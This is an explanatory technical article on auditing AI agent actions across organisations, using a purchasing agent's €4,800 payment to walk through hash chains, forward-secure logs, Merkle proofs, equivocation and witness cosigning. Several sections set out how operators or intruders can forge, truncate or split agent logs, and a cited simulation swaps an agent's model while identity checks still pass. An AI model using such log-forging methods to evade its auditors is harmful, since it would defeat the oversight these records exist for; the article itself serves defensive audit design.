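# Cross-node verification of AI system actions in distributed deployments

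## The nodes, the records and the questions a check can answer

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that turns the model's output into actions, such as placing an order or changing a file. When an action reaches other organisations' machines, several computers may each record it. Cross-node verification uses these separate records to check what the agent did. The usual alternative is an audit log on the machine where the agent runs.

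Here, a node is a computer, or a service run by one administrator, that takes part in the agent's actions or checks them. An action is a step with an effect outside the model. A record is a stored statement that a given action took place, with its writer, content and time.

People have kept software logs for decades, but agents make this harder. A reader can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, whereas an agent produces a long chain of steps, some of which start other programs, and often nobody looks at the chain until something has gone wrong. For this reason, the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, includes auditability among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both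 while it runs and afterwards.

### One purchase, from model output to payment

A manufacturing firm runs a purchasing agent on node A. The agent orders 200 filter cartridges from a supplier, whose order system is node B, and pays €4,800 for them through the firm's bank, whose payment gateway is node G. Seven further nodes, W1 to W7, are witnesses. They belong to outside parties and take no part in the trade. A node that keeps a log periodically sends the witnesses a checkpoint, which is a signed summary of the log's length and contents. Each witness signs the new checkpoint after confirming that it extends the last one it received. The witnesses do not receive the order itself.

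Node A has at least two parts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model, which plans, from the harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The harness usually also writes the agent's log. The operator is the firm that runs the agent and its harness, and the counterparty is whoever is at the other end of an action (here B or G).

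To make the payment, the harness first sends the model its instructions and the state of order 7114. The model, which often runs on the servers of the company that sells it, returns a text request for the harness to pay B €4,800. No money has moved at this point. The harness reads the text, perhaps waits for a manager to approve the payment, and sends an instruction across the network to G. G debits the firm's account and replies. The harness passes the reply to the model, which plans the next step. The earlier order to B took the same route.

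A record can arise at every stop on the way, and different people control the stops:

| Place | Who controls it | What a record there can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor's servers | The vendor | Input, output, time and account of each model call |
| Harness on A | The firm | Whatever steps the harness's code writes down |
| Approval service | The firm, preferably another team | Who approved which payment, and when |
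| Network exit from A | The firm's IT team or its hosting company | Requests that left and replies that came back |
| Node B | The supplier | Orders received, goods dispatched |
| Node G | The bank | Instructions received, money moved |
| W1 to W7 | Outside parties | Checkpoints of other nodes' logs, without the contents |

In practice, most of these places go unused. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the agent's record in every one. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the typical log as a plain file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Other copies do exist, though. When Dai and colleagues asked a model vendor for its stored copies of 708 model calls, all 708 were byte-for-byte identical to those in a log the researchers had kept outside the harness.

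No single node's records cover the whole action. The vendor has the model's request to pay but cannot tell whether any money moved, and the bank knows that money moved but not which model, if any, requested it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this an observability gap and illustrates it with the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct what the attacking agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. Nobody knew that the evaluation had produced the attack until the two investigations connected, because nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI.

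In a purchase, unlike a break-in, the buyer and supplier know each other's identities, but someone still has to collect the evidence. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), which considers a procurement agent dealing with a supplier, points out that adopting a common protocol for connecting agents to tools does not settle how long anyone keeps evidence or who had authority to agree to what. Payment protocols go further. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* provides for a signed checkout mandate covering what the agent buys and a linked mandate covering the payment, each with a receipt, and describes how the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. The merchant receives the checkout mandate, so both sides hold at least that record.

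When several agents are involved, the Singapore Consensus assigns the task of making these records fit together to "whoever operates the orchestration layer", meaning the software that hands out work among the agents. That is sensible when one company runs all the agents, but in the purchase the firm, the supplier and the bank each run their own systems, and nobody has authority over all three. The nearest thing to an orchestrator is the firm's harness on A, and the firm's own conduct might be in dispute. The three also can't simply pool their logs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log may contain the full task, personal data and details of access credentials, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. Many techniques in this field are designed to let parties check one another without a common authority and without handing over all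 their records.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output. Changing €4,800 to €4,900 in an order changes the output beyond recognition, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash (brute force would take about 2^128 attempts). So if B keeps the hash of an order and somebody later presents a file as that order, B can hash the file and compare. This works only if the person who might alter the order cannot also replace the stored hash. Including the hash of the previous entry in each log entry makes the log a hash chain and allows the same check on its entries.

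A digital signature ties data to a key. Node A generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message. If even one character changes, the check fails. B can therefore use A's signed order to show a court or any other third party that it did not invent the order. An entry in B's own database would not show this, because B could have written it itself.

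A sender's signature on a message does not prove that the recipient received it. Sorokin (2022), in *Towards Auditable Distributed Systems*, gives the example of a flight-booking provider that denies having received a travel agency's payment. To prove receipt, the agency needs something that the provider signed.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these bytes. To link the key to the firm, B also needs a statement of whose key it is, normally a certificate. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a scheme for agents that deal with other organisations. Each agent has a key pair, and its identifier is the SHA-256 hash of its public key. Its home organisation issues a certificate that ties the identifier to the organisation. The receiving side checks the signature and the certificate before its own agent acts on the request. These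 checks depend on the private key staying secret. Sorokin concedes that an attacker who stole every party's private key could fabricate all the evidence for an event that never happened.

A signed statement can still be false. If A signs "the supplier shipped damaged goods", everyone can verify that A's key signed the complaint, but the signature doesn't show whether the goods were damaged.

### Nodes that stop and nodes that lie

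Engineers classify faults by how a broken node can behave. A node with a crash fault works correctly until some moment and then sends nothing. A Byzantine fault is any departure from the agreed protocol, including sending false messages. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. A Byzantine node might report that an order never came, or give different answers depending on who asks. The cause need not be malicious, since a software bug or a bad memory chip can produce the same false messages.

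If nodes can only crash, any surviving record is true, so a checker needs only one copy. Byzantine nodes may leave false records, so the checker also needs signatures, additional copies from other parties, or both. Byzantine behaviour is hard to rule out where organisations have money at stake. Sorokin lists fraud alongside hardware faults and cyberattacks as a risk when different providers run the parts of one system, because a provider may gain by cheating.

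A missing reply is hard to interpret under either assumption. Suppose A sends the payment instruction and gets no reply. G may have crashed before or just after moving the money. The network may have lost the reply, or G may be withholding one. A cannot distinguish these cases from its own log, which contains an instruction and no response in each.

### What "verified" can mean

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that nobody use "verified" as a free-standing claim, and asks for the name of the validator, the source of the evidence and how separate the validator is from the actor. One should also ask what was verified. At least six different questions hide behind the word:

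- Has anyone changed the record since its writer wrote it or committed to it? This is integrity.
- Do all parties see the same history, or has a node shown one log to the bank and another to the auditors?
- If something went wrong, which node is at fault, and is there evidence that would convince an outsider?
- Is anything missing? A log is complete when every action in scope has a record.
- Did the stated model, running in the stated software, produce the action?
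- Was the action permitted?

A duplicated payment shows how much the answers can differ. The harness on A sends G an instruction to pay €4,800. G debits the account but crashes before it can reply. After getting no reply, the harness resends the instruction, and G, now restarted, debits another €4,800 because it lacks the duplicate detection that a well-built gateway would have. The harness logs a payment only when it receives a reply, so A's log contains one payment and G's contains two.

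Nobody has tampered with A's log, and its signatures are valid. All seven witnesses hold the same checkpoint, so A has not shown different logs to different people. An auditor who stopped here could honestly write "verified" in the report, even though the firm had lost €4,800. Comparing A's log with G's shows that A's is incomplete. The manager approved one payment, so one of the two debits was unauthorized. The vendor's records contain only one model output, which requests one payment. Ordinary retry code in the harness caused the repeat, and checking which model was running would not have caught it.

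Fault is the hardest of the six to settle here. Both instructions carry A's signature, so the firm cannot deny having sent them unless someone stole A's key. What the firm and the bank agreed beforehand determines whether A should have asked about the first payment before trying again or G should have spotted the duplicate. If they agreed nothing, the logs cannot settle who was at fault.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem in a similar way. An auditor asks what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Nian, Yuan and colleagues argue that each of these can fail while the other four hold. Their scale for trustworthy evidence runs from no protection to signed records. That may be enough for a log that only one party reads, but when there are several readers, a node can sign two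 contradictory logs and give each reader a different one with a valid signature.

Nguyen and Husain simulated an attack that swapped an agent's model for another but left its key and certificate unchanged. The agent still passed the identity checks, and the attack succeeded every time when those were the only checks. Comparing the running model with the approved one stopped it every time. This is further evidence that whether an agent holds the right key and whether it runs the approved model are separate questions. The whole simulation ran in a single process, so it gives little evidence of how well a model check would work between real organisations.

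An action can be unauthorised even when all the records of it agree. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked case, constructed for teaching, in which an agent emails a document to an outside address. The agent's log and the mail gateway's log agree on the recipient and on the hash of the attachment, and the agent's log also records that a user clicked a confirmation in the chat window. But company policy requires an approval from a separate authorisation server, and that server's log, which is complete for the period, contains none, so the email broke the policy. For another email in the same case, the server's log for the relevant hour has been lost. Zhao and colleagues insist that the verdict there is "undecidable", because an approval absent from the surviving records may still have existed. "Not verified" is therefore as ambiguous as "verified", since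 it can mean either that the check found a violation or that nobody can now tell whether there was one.

### Matching records, bad purchases

The firm may have bought 200 cartridges that fit none of its machines even if A, B and G hold matching signed records, the manager's approval covers the exact amount, and the approved model produced the request. The records establish what the agent ordered and paid, but judging whether the purchase was a good idea requires information about the firm's machines.

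The approval does not close this gap. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) says that signed payment mandates are strong evidence for the facts they contain, but do not show that the signed cart matched what the person had asked for. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that no record can show what an approver understood. A manager who approves forty orders a day without reading them leaves the same record as one who reads every order.

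The model's intentions, if that is the right word, are even harder to check. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that execution logs capture the effects of an action, while the grounds for authorising it are often in prompts and working context that the system discards when the task ends. A firm can keep that material, including any explanation the model wrote for choosing this supplier. It would then have good evidence that the model wrote the explanation, but not that the explanation describes what drove the choice. Dai and colleagues make the same distinction about the log they kept outside the harness, where an entry shows that the agent said something but not that it was true.

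## What an audit log on one machine can prove

Suppose an auditor looking into the cartridge purchase has only the log that the harness wrote on node A. In most agent software this log is an ordinary file or database, where an administrator can change a line and leave no trace. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, surveyed eleven agent-tracing tools and found none that would reveal a change to a stored record. (The survey relied on the tools' documentation and appears in a paper that presents a rival system.)

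Several techniques make an audit log on one machine harder to falsify. How well they work depends on who is trying to falsify it, because an intruder, an employee with administrator rights and the firm itself have different access.

### Hash chains

Each hash in a hash chain covers the current entry and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), entry_i)

H is the hash function, entry_i is the content of the i-th entry, and h_0 is a fixed, public starting value, such as a string of zeros. Each hash is an input to the next, so the latest hash depends on every entry so far. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published the idea in 1991 as a way to timestamp documents.

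Here is node A's log of the purchase. The four-character hashes are invented, and real ones have 64 characters.

| i | Entry | Stored hash h_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Order 7114: 200 cartridges from B | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 09:04 Manager approves payment of €4,800 to B | c27e |
| 3 | 09:05 Instruct G to pay B €4,800 | 90bd |
| 4 | 09:06 G confirms payment | 51d8 |

Some weeks later, an employee who wants the duplicated payment to look approved changes €4,800 in entry 2 to €9,600. The auditor checks the log by recomputing each hash, starting from h_0. Entry 1 gives 3fa1, which matches the file. The edited entry 2 gives, say, 7b06, but the file contains c27e, so the check fails there.

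The employee could have overwritten c27e with 7b06. Entry 2 would then pass, but the auditor would feed 7b06 into the hash for entry 3 and get something other than 90bd. Replacing 90bd with the new result would move the failure to entry 4. Deleting entry 2, or swapping it with entry 3, would break the chain in the same way.

### What the holder of the log can still do

But the employee can correct the hash of entry 4 too. The calculation involves no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can recompute every hash from the edit onwards and save a chain that passes every check. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft log format for agents, puts the time to prepare and hash one record at about a tenth of a millisecond. At that speed, rehashing a busy agent's whole day of 10,000 records would take about a second.

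A hash chain therefore exposes an edit only to someone who keeps a copy of a later hash where the editor cannot alter it. If the auditor wrote down 51d8 on the day of the purchase, she will see that the resealed file ends in a different hash and know that something changed. That one hash covers all four entries, and she can record it without seeing any of them.

Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier than editing them. If the employee deletes entries 3 and 4, the remaining two form a valid chain without any recalculation, and the firm appears to have approved a payment that it never made. The auditor's copy of h_4 would expose this as well. But she can't detect the deletion of entries added after her most recent copy, so if that copy were h_2, nothing she held would conflict with the shortened log.

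The auditor's copies do not help if an entry was false when the harness wrote it. Suppose no manager approved anything and the harness wrote entry 2 anyway. The hashes are correct, and her 51d8 matches, because she copied the hash of a false history. Stone (2026) concedes in *AIVS*, another draft format, that an agent in control of its own logging can build a fraudulent but consistent chain from the start. The copies also do not help if the harness never recorded an action.

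Signing the latest hash prevents a backup contractor who can write to the file but doesn't have A's private key from resealing it convincingly. The firm's own administrator, however, can probably get at both the file and the key. Seyedkazemi Ardebili is unusually explicit about this kind of risk and lists the parties that a user of NovaFabric has to trust. The most important is whoever holds the signing key, because that person can sign a false record and no later check will detect it.

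### Forward-secure logging

An intruder who breaks into A may find the signing key along with the log. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined the property that would help, now usually called forward security or forward integrity. It requires that entries written before the break-in stay protected even if the intruder gets everything on the machine at that time.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap way to achieve it. A shares a secret starting key, k_1, with a trusted machine, which could be the auditor's server. It then writes each entry in three steps:

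1. A computes the chain hash h_i as before.
2. A uses the current key k_i to compute a message authentication code (MAC) over h_i, and stores it with the entry. A MAC is a short check value that nobody can produce without the key.
3. A computes the next key, k_(i+1) = H(k_i), and permanently erases k_i.

The auditor's server still has k_1, so it can derive every later key and check every MAC. An intruder who finds k_4 cannot work out k_3, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. The full scheme also encrypts each entry under a key derived from k_i, so the intruder cannot read the older entries.

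Suppose an intruder takes over A just after it has finished entry 3, and finds k_4. To change entry 2 he would need a MAC made with k_2, which no longer exists on the machine. He can delete entries 2 and 3 but can't write replacements, and the auditor's server will notice the gap when it next sees the log. He also can't pretend that the log ended after entry 1, because a finished log needs a closing entry, and a closing entry in position 2 would need k_2. He has the right keys for entry 4 onwards, so he can write whatever he likes there.

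This improves on a plain chain, but it has limits. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the 1998 conference version, Schneier and Kelsey point out that a careful attacker might leave the old entries alone, carry on logging normally, and stage a fake break-in some hours after the real one. An investigator would then know that the entries before the real break-in were sound, but not when it happened. An intruder who arrives in the short time before A erases k_i can also alter entry i.

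The scheme also relies on A erasing its keys. An intruder who arrives later can't recover erased keys, but an operator who controlled the machine from the beginning could have kept a copy of k_1 and used it to rewrite the whole log with valid MACs. Schneier and Kelsey suggest their method for computers whose keepers might want to "rewrite history". As far as I can tell from the mechanism, that use depends on hardware that prevents the keeper from obtaining the keys.

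The auditor's server could forge entries too, since it holds k_1. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) addresses this by using public-key cryptography to separate creating a log from verifying it, so a checker need not hold a key that can write entries.

Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets. They say the problem disappears if the machine has a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one, because it can send each entry there as it writes it. A purchasing agent has to be online to buy anything, so node A comes close to having such a connection. Koisser and Sadeghi (2023), in *Accountability of Things*, object that such a connection is hard to guarantee, especially when the attacker can manipulate the machine at one end. In their design, each device sends hashes and timestamps to a trusted log service when it can, and a hash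 chain protects the entries written between submissions. If A sent out its latest hash every minute, forward security would matter mainly for the last minute's entries.

### Write-once storage and separate log devices

None of the methods described so far prevents anyone from deleting a log. Schneier and Kelsey say that no cryptographic method can, and that preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase what it has written, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They note that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Sharif lists modern equivalents, including cloud storage under a legal hold and databases that accept only additions.

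Write-once storage also preserves the original content. With her copy of 51d8, the auditor can tell that somebody changed the log, but not that the approval used to be for €4,800. A write-once copy would show her the original amount. Keeping that copy on another machine guards against losing A altogether, which is a practical worry. Brian Kuan, who wrote the logging package halo-record, told Help Net Security (*Halo-record*) that Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the attacking agent's logs after the July break-in.

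A firm can also move the logging itself off the host. A gateway between A and the network could record each request before forwarding it, and neither the agent nor an intruder on A could edit those records. This is better than having the harness write the only record, but it covers only traffic that passes through the gateway.

The administrator still has plenty of options:

- Switch off the forwarding for an hour and blame a fault.
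- Change the harness so that it sends false entries, which the storage will then faithfully preserve.
- Fill a new write-once device with an invented history and present it as the original, if nobody outside the firm has a hash or serial number from the real one.
- Use administrator rights on the log device, if the same team runs both machines.

Trusted hardware can attest to which logging software is running, but that software may still receive false input.

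Sharif recommends that someone other than the agent's operator run the append-only store, and that the parties compare it with the operator's working copy hourly or daily, which would deal with the last item on the list. But Sharif also claims that an independent recording component "has no incentive to omit or alter records", and counts a gateway or a separate process beside the agent as independent. The gateway's owner may have such an incentive. In the draft's worked example of a £500 transfer, the payment agent and the gateway that records its actions have addresses under the same company's domain.

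### Current formats for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* and *AIVS* are drafts that individuals posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Both are works in progress and may change or lapse. The IETF's tracker listed the March 2026 version of Sharif's draft as an individual document with no publication stream. Its current version expires in February 2027, and Stone's draft expires in March.

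Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields per record, including the agent's identifier and version, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. Signatures are optional. The records contain hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the raw data, so the firm has to store the payment instruction elsewhere if it wants anyone to check it.

The draft's most useful feature for the purchase is its requirement that systems classed as high-risk under EU law write one record before any action that moves money and another afterwards. If the harness on A had followed this rule for every attempt, its log would have shown two payment instructions and one reply, revealing the duplicate payment without the bank's log. However, the timing of each record is still reported only by the harness itself. A hash chain fixes the order of the records, but it can't show whether the money had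 already moved when the harness wrote the first one.

Some of the draft's provisions for honest operators could also help dishonest ones. To comply with privacy law, an operator may replace a record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash. The operator supplies the reason for the deletion, and validators accept the break in the chain. The draft also treats a session without a closing record as one that ended abnormally, so a log with its last hour cut off looks like the log of a machine that crashed. However, Sharif advises operators to store each session's final hash in a separate append-only system, which would expose a later cut.

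AIVS packages a session's log with a signature, a public key and a short Python program that checks the chain. B could run the check without an account or a network connection. However, each row's hash covers seven fields, such as the time, the tool's name and the cost of the action, but not the inputs and outputs. An employee could therefore change the payee in A's log from the supplier to somebody else, and every hash and signature would still match.

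Stone says the omission is deliberate because it lets operators redact inputs and shorten outputs without breaking the chain. But the draft already requires redaction before hashing, so the hash could have covered the redacted inputs. The omission also undermines the claim that a bundle can prove exactly which JavaScript an agent ran, since both the code and its hash are among the unprotected inputs.

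The draft's verification steps have a second gap. One step checks the hashes of the rows, and another checks the signature on the stored hash of the whole session. Neither recomputes the session hash from the rows and compares it with the signed one, so somebody could delete rows from the end, leave the signature file unchanged and pass both checks. A verifier could easily add this comparison. Recipients should still get the verification program and the public key from somewhere other than the bundle, because a forger could replace both.

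Kuan's *halo-record* is working software, though he says its adopters are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. One line of Python wraps an agent and records its tool calls in a hash chain that starts from 64 zeros. Anyone can check the chain without a secret key. The documentation warns that an operator could remove an embarrassing day's entries and recompute the hashes, or keep an action out of the log from the start.

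It treats this as a problem only of completeness, and maintains that a chain held by the operator still proves that nobody edited the entries. That claims too much, because an operator who can reseal the chain after deleting a day of entries can use the same calculation to reseal it after changing an amount. Detecting either change requires an outside party that holds an earlier hash. Halo-record provides for such a party, which stores the number of records and the latest hash, and the documentation acknowledges that customers need a reason to trust that party.

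### When one machine is enough

Keeping a log on one machine takes little time or storage. Sharif estimates about 2 milliseconds per record, including a signature, and 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year for an agent that produces 10,000 records a day. These figures are the draft's own benchmarks on unspecified "commodity hardware", but they would have to be far too low for time or storage to become an obstacle. By comparison, a timestamp from an outside authority takes 50 to 200 milliseconds.

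A can also keep logging while B, G and every outside party are unreachable, and its log may hold the only records of failed attempts. Local logging can still lose entries. NovaFabric never makes the agent wait for the log, so it drops or summarises events when its local storage fills up.

The log on A can be far more detailed than a log on any other machine. B can record that an order arrived, but A can record which suppliers the agent compared, what each tool returned, which version of the software was running and who approved the payment. NovaFabric's format has fifteen kinds of item for these details, including model calls, file changes and human approvals. The firm can keep all of it without showing its prompts or its suppliers' prices to anyone.

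For a firm investigating its own agent, this is often sufficient. An intruder might break into A a month after the purchase and alter the record of order 7114. The firm can detect the change if it used forward-secure logging or had copied its hashes to a machine the intruder couldn't reach. It doesn't matter that the firm could have forged the log, because it has no reason to deceive itself.

If the supplier disputes what the agent ordered, the firm can produce a log that passes every check. But the firm also controls the machine, the keys and the software that wrote the entries. Without a hash or a record from outside the firm, B cannot tell the original log from one that the firm later rewrote.

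## Detecting a node that shows different logs to different parties

One fix is for the firm to send the supplier the latest hash of its log every day. B would then notice if the firm rewrote anything later. But the firm could keep two logs from the start, and send hashes of one to the supplier and hashes of the other to the bank:

| i | Log that A shows the supplier | Log that A shows the bank |
|---|---|---|
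| 1 | 09:00 Order 7114: 200 cartridges from B | 09:00 Order 7114: 200 cartridges from B |
| 2 | 09:04 Manager approves payment of €4,800 to B | 09:04 Manager approves payment of €4,800 to B |
| 3 | 09:05 Instruct G to pay B €4,800 | 09:05 Manager withdraws approval |
| 4 | 09:06 G confirms payment | 09:06 Agent's payment rights suspended |

The firm can use the left-hand log to get B to ship the cartridges. It can use the other to claim to the bank that somebody stole its key and sent the payment instruction after the manager had changed his mind, and ask for its €4,800 back. Each log is a correct hash chain with A's valid signature on the latest hash, so B and G will find nothing wrong when they check their copies. Forward-secure keys and write-once storage don't help, because the firm never edits or deletes anything.

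A node equivocates, or presents a split view, when it signs or shows conflicting histories to different parties. If B and G compare the hashes they hold for entry 4, A's signatures on them prove that it equivocated, but the difficulty is bringing the two hashes together.

### Fork consistency

*Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) shows what a dishonest server can still do undetected when its users sign everything. SUNDR stores shared files on a server that nobody has to trust. In the simplest version, the server keeps a list of every read and write. Before adding an operation, a user checks that the history still contains their own last operation, then signs the new operation together with the whole history before it.

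Suppose Alice changes a file and the server hides the change from Bob, who then signs a history without it. Alice will then sign only histories that include her change, and Bob will sign only extensions of the one he signed. The server can't show Bob anything Alice does next, because her signature would cover a history that lacks his last operation. It must keep showing them separate histories permanently. Li and colleagues call this guarantee fork consistency, meaning that if one user accepts another's change, the two had identical views at least until that change.

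Signing whole histories would use far too much bandwidth, so the real system has each user sign a snapshot that contains a version number for every user. Snapshot x comes before snapshot y if no number in x is larger than the corresponding number in y. If the server is honest, one of any two snapshots always comes before the other. If the last common snapshot was (Alice 2, Bob 1), the attack leads Alice to sign (Alice 3, Bob 1) and Bob to sign (Alice 2, Bob 2). Neither comes before the other, so anyone who sees both knows that the server has forked the history.

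Node A is in the server's position. If A showed the bank entry 5 from the supplier's log, the hash would not match the one that G computes from its own entry 4. A would have to keep writing separate entries for G, starting with the fifth, for as long as the bank kept checking, which is easy for software.

If B and G never compare their logs, they won't learn that the logs differ. Li and colleagues say that fork consistency is the strongest integrity guarantee possible without a trusted party online. For a stronger guarantee, they suggest a trusted "time stamp box" that updates a single file every five seconds. Any two users who see its updates know that the server can have separated them for at most five seconds.

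### Merkle trees

Two hashes are easy to compare if they cover logs of the same length. But if B holds a hash from Monday and G holds one from Thursday, somebody has to show that Thursday's log extends Monday's. With an ordinary hash chain, the checker needs everything A added in between, which is slow for a long log and may reveal the firm's other purchases. Maniatis and Baker, in *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists*, shorten the work by adding links that jump over many entries. The more common solution is a Merkle tree, which arranges the hashes as a tree instead of a chain.

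Suppose A's log has grown to eight entries. A hashes each entry to get m1 to m8, then hashes neighbouring results together in pairs until one hash is left:

```
                       root
            m1234               m5678
        m12       m34       m56       m78
       m1  m2    m3  m4    m5  m6    m7  m8
```

So m12 = H(m1, m2), m1234 = H(m12, m34) and root = H(m1234, m5678). The root depends on all eight entries. A signs the root together with the number of entries and the time to produce a checkpoint. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) describes a format in which a checkpoint takes up 112 bytes, including a 64-byte signature.

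An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log that a checkpoint covers. Suppose B has a copy of entry 3 and A's checkpoint. A sends B three hashes, m4, m12 and m5678, and B does the following:

1. Hash entry 3 to get m3.
2. Hash m3 with m4 to get m34.
3. Hash m12 with m34 to get m1234.
4. Hash m1234 with m5678, and compare the result with the root in the checkpoint.

If they match, entry 3 is in the log. To pass off a false entry 3, A would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. B learns nothing useful about the other seven entries, unless it can guess the exact text of entry 4 and test the guess against m4.

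A consistency proof shows that a later log only added entries to an earlier one. Suppose witness W1 has A's checkpoint from when the log had six entries. The root was then H(m1234, m56). A sends W1 the new checkpoint with m1234, m56 and m78, and W1 does the following:

1. Hash m1234 with m56, and compare the result with the old root.
2. Hash m56 with m78 to get m5678.
3. Hash m1234 with m5678, and compare the result with the new root.

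If both comparisons succeed, W1 has verified, without seeing any entries, that the first six are the same in both logs. If A had changed entry 2 in the meantime, m1234 would be different in the new tree, and no single value could satisfy both comparisons.

Doubling the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. In a log of 2^20 entries (just over a million), a proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, whereas checking an early entry in a hash chain of that length could take a million hash computations. Consistency proofs also grow with the logarithm of the log's length. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed them on a log of 2^26 entries that had grown by about 30 since the last check. Producing the proof and checking it took 6 microseconds each, while verifying one signature took 184.

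These proofs don't expose equivocation on their own. A can build one tree for the supplier's log and another for the bank's, and keep giving each party valid proofs from that party's tree indefinitely. The proofs make checkpoints of different lengths comparable, but someone still has to compare the supplier's checkpoints with the bank's.

### Comparing checkpoints afterwards

The simplest way is gossip, in which the parties that read a log exchange the checkpoints they have received. B and G could do this by email. If two checkpoints have the same number of entries but different roots, A's two signatures prove to anyone that A equivocated. If the numbers differ, B and G ask A for a consistency proof. If A doesn't provide one, that would be suspicious, though A might be offline.

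Gossip has a poor record in practice. Meiklejohn and colleagues quote an assessment that there was "next to no deployment in the wild", and blame designs that need changes to the internet's infrastructure, communication among many participants, or a blockchain. Most of that record concerns web browsers, which have no standard way to contact one another. A bank and a supplier are better placed, since both run permanent servers and know the firm. But each must know who else reads A's log. A firm with 300 suppliers could show a false log to only one of them, and to detect this, that supplier would have to compare checkpoints with someone who was shown a different log.

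*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) addresses this problem for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system that distributes software updates to its users. Gossip would require trustworthy monitors for users to contact, and Debian would probably end up running them itself, even though their purpose is to check on Debian. Hof and Carle instead have the update log submit each new root as an entry in a second log, run by another organisation. A user's software checks that the root it received is in the second log. Monitors read every root the update log has submitted and recompute each one from the update log's entries, so a root from a forked version would stand out.

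The first log's operator cannot tell which users make the extra check, so users who skip it get some protection too. The second log only has to accept one new type of entry, which makes it easier to find an organisation willing to help. In the purchase, A could submit its roots to a log run by a trade association. Hof and Carle concede that the scheme offers no security if the operators of the two logs collude.

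Detection may also come too late. By the time B and G compare checkpoints, B may have shipped the cartridges and G may have refunded the €4,800.

### Cosigning before anyone relies on a checkpoint

In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) move the comparison to before the client accepts a statement. The log's operator sends each new statement to a group of witnesses, who check it and add their signatures. A client rejects any statement with too few signatures. The client can check the signatures offline, so the method works even when an attacker controls the client's internet connection and could block gossip.

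The CoSi protocol merges the witnesses' signatures into one that is typically shorter than 100 bytes. In a test with simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds, it gathered cosignatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds. Collecting them separately became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses.

Seven witnesses don't need this machinery. Meiklejohn and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a simpler protocol in which the witnesses never talk to one another. For node A it would run like this:

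1. A sends its new checkpoint to W1 to W7.
2. Each witness that is online checks A's signature and replies with the latest checkpoint of A's log that it has stored.
3. A sends a consistency proof between the two checkpoints.
4. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new checkpoint. If not, it can send both checkpoints and the failed proof to an auditor.

Before relying on A's log, G asks the witnesses for their recent checkpoints. Each witness signs the checkpoints it sends, and G accepts the newest one that enough witnesses have signed. G decides what counts as enough, and could require a signature from a witness it chooses.

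A witness that has stored a checkpoint from the supplier's log will refuse one from the bank's log, because A cannot produce a consistency proof between them. In a simulation with few servers and reliable witnesses, a new checkpoint took about half a second to reach enough witnesses, and a client took another fifth of a second to collect their signatures. That delay hardly matters for a payment that has already waited for a manager's approval.

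### How many cosignatures are enough

Suppose there are N witnesses, at most f of them faulty, and a client requires t cosignatures. A faulty witness may do anything, including signing whatever A sends it. An honest witness never signs two conflicting checkpoints, because neither extends the other.

Take any two conflicting checkpoints. Each of the N − f honest witnesses has signed at most one of them, and each of the f faulty witnesses may have signed both. Together the two checkpoints can have at most

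(N − f) + 2f = N + f

cosignatures. Clients would accept both only if they had at least 2t between them. This is impossible if 2t is greater than N + f, which gives the threshold:

t > (N + f) / 2

With seven witnesses, two of them faulty, t must be greater than 4.5, so G and B should each require five cosignatures. The firm would then need ten for its two logs and could get at most nine. If G and B each required only four, the firm could get enough for both logs. The two faulty witnesses would sign both checkpoints, two honest witnesses would sign the supplier's, and two other honest witnesses would sign the bank's.

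The log must also keep operating if the faulty witnesses refuse to sign. It does here, because the five honest witnesses can supply the five cosignatures it needs. In general, this requires N − f ≥ t. Combined with the threshold, that condition means N must be greater than 3f, a bound that also appears in protocols for Byzantine agreement.

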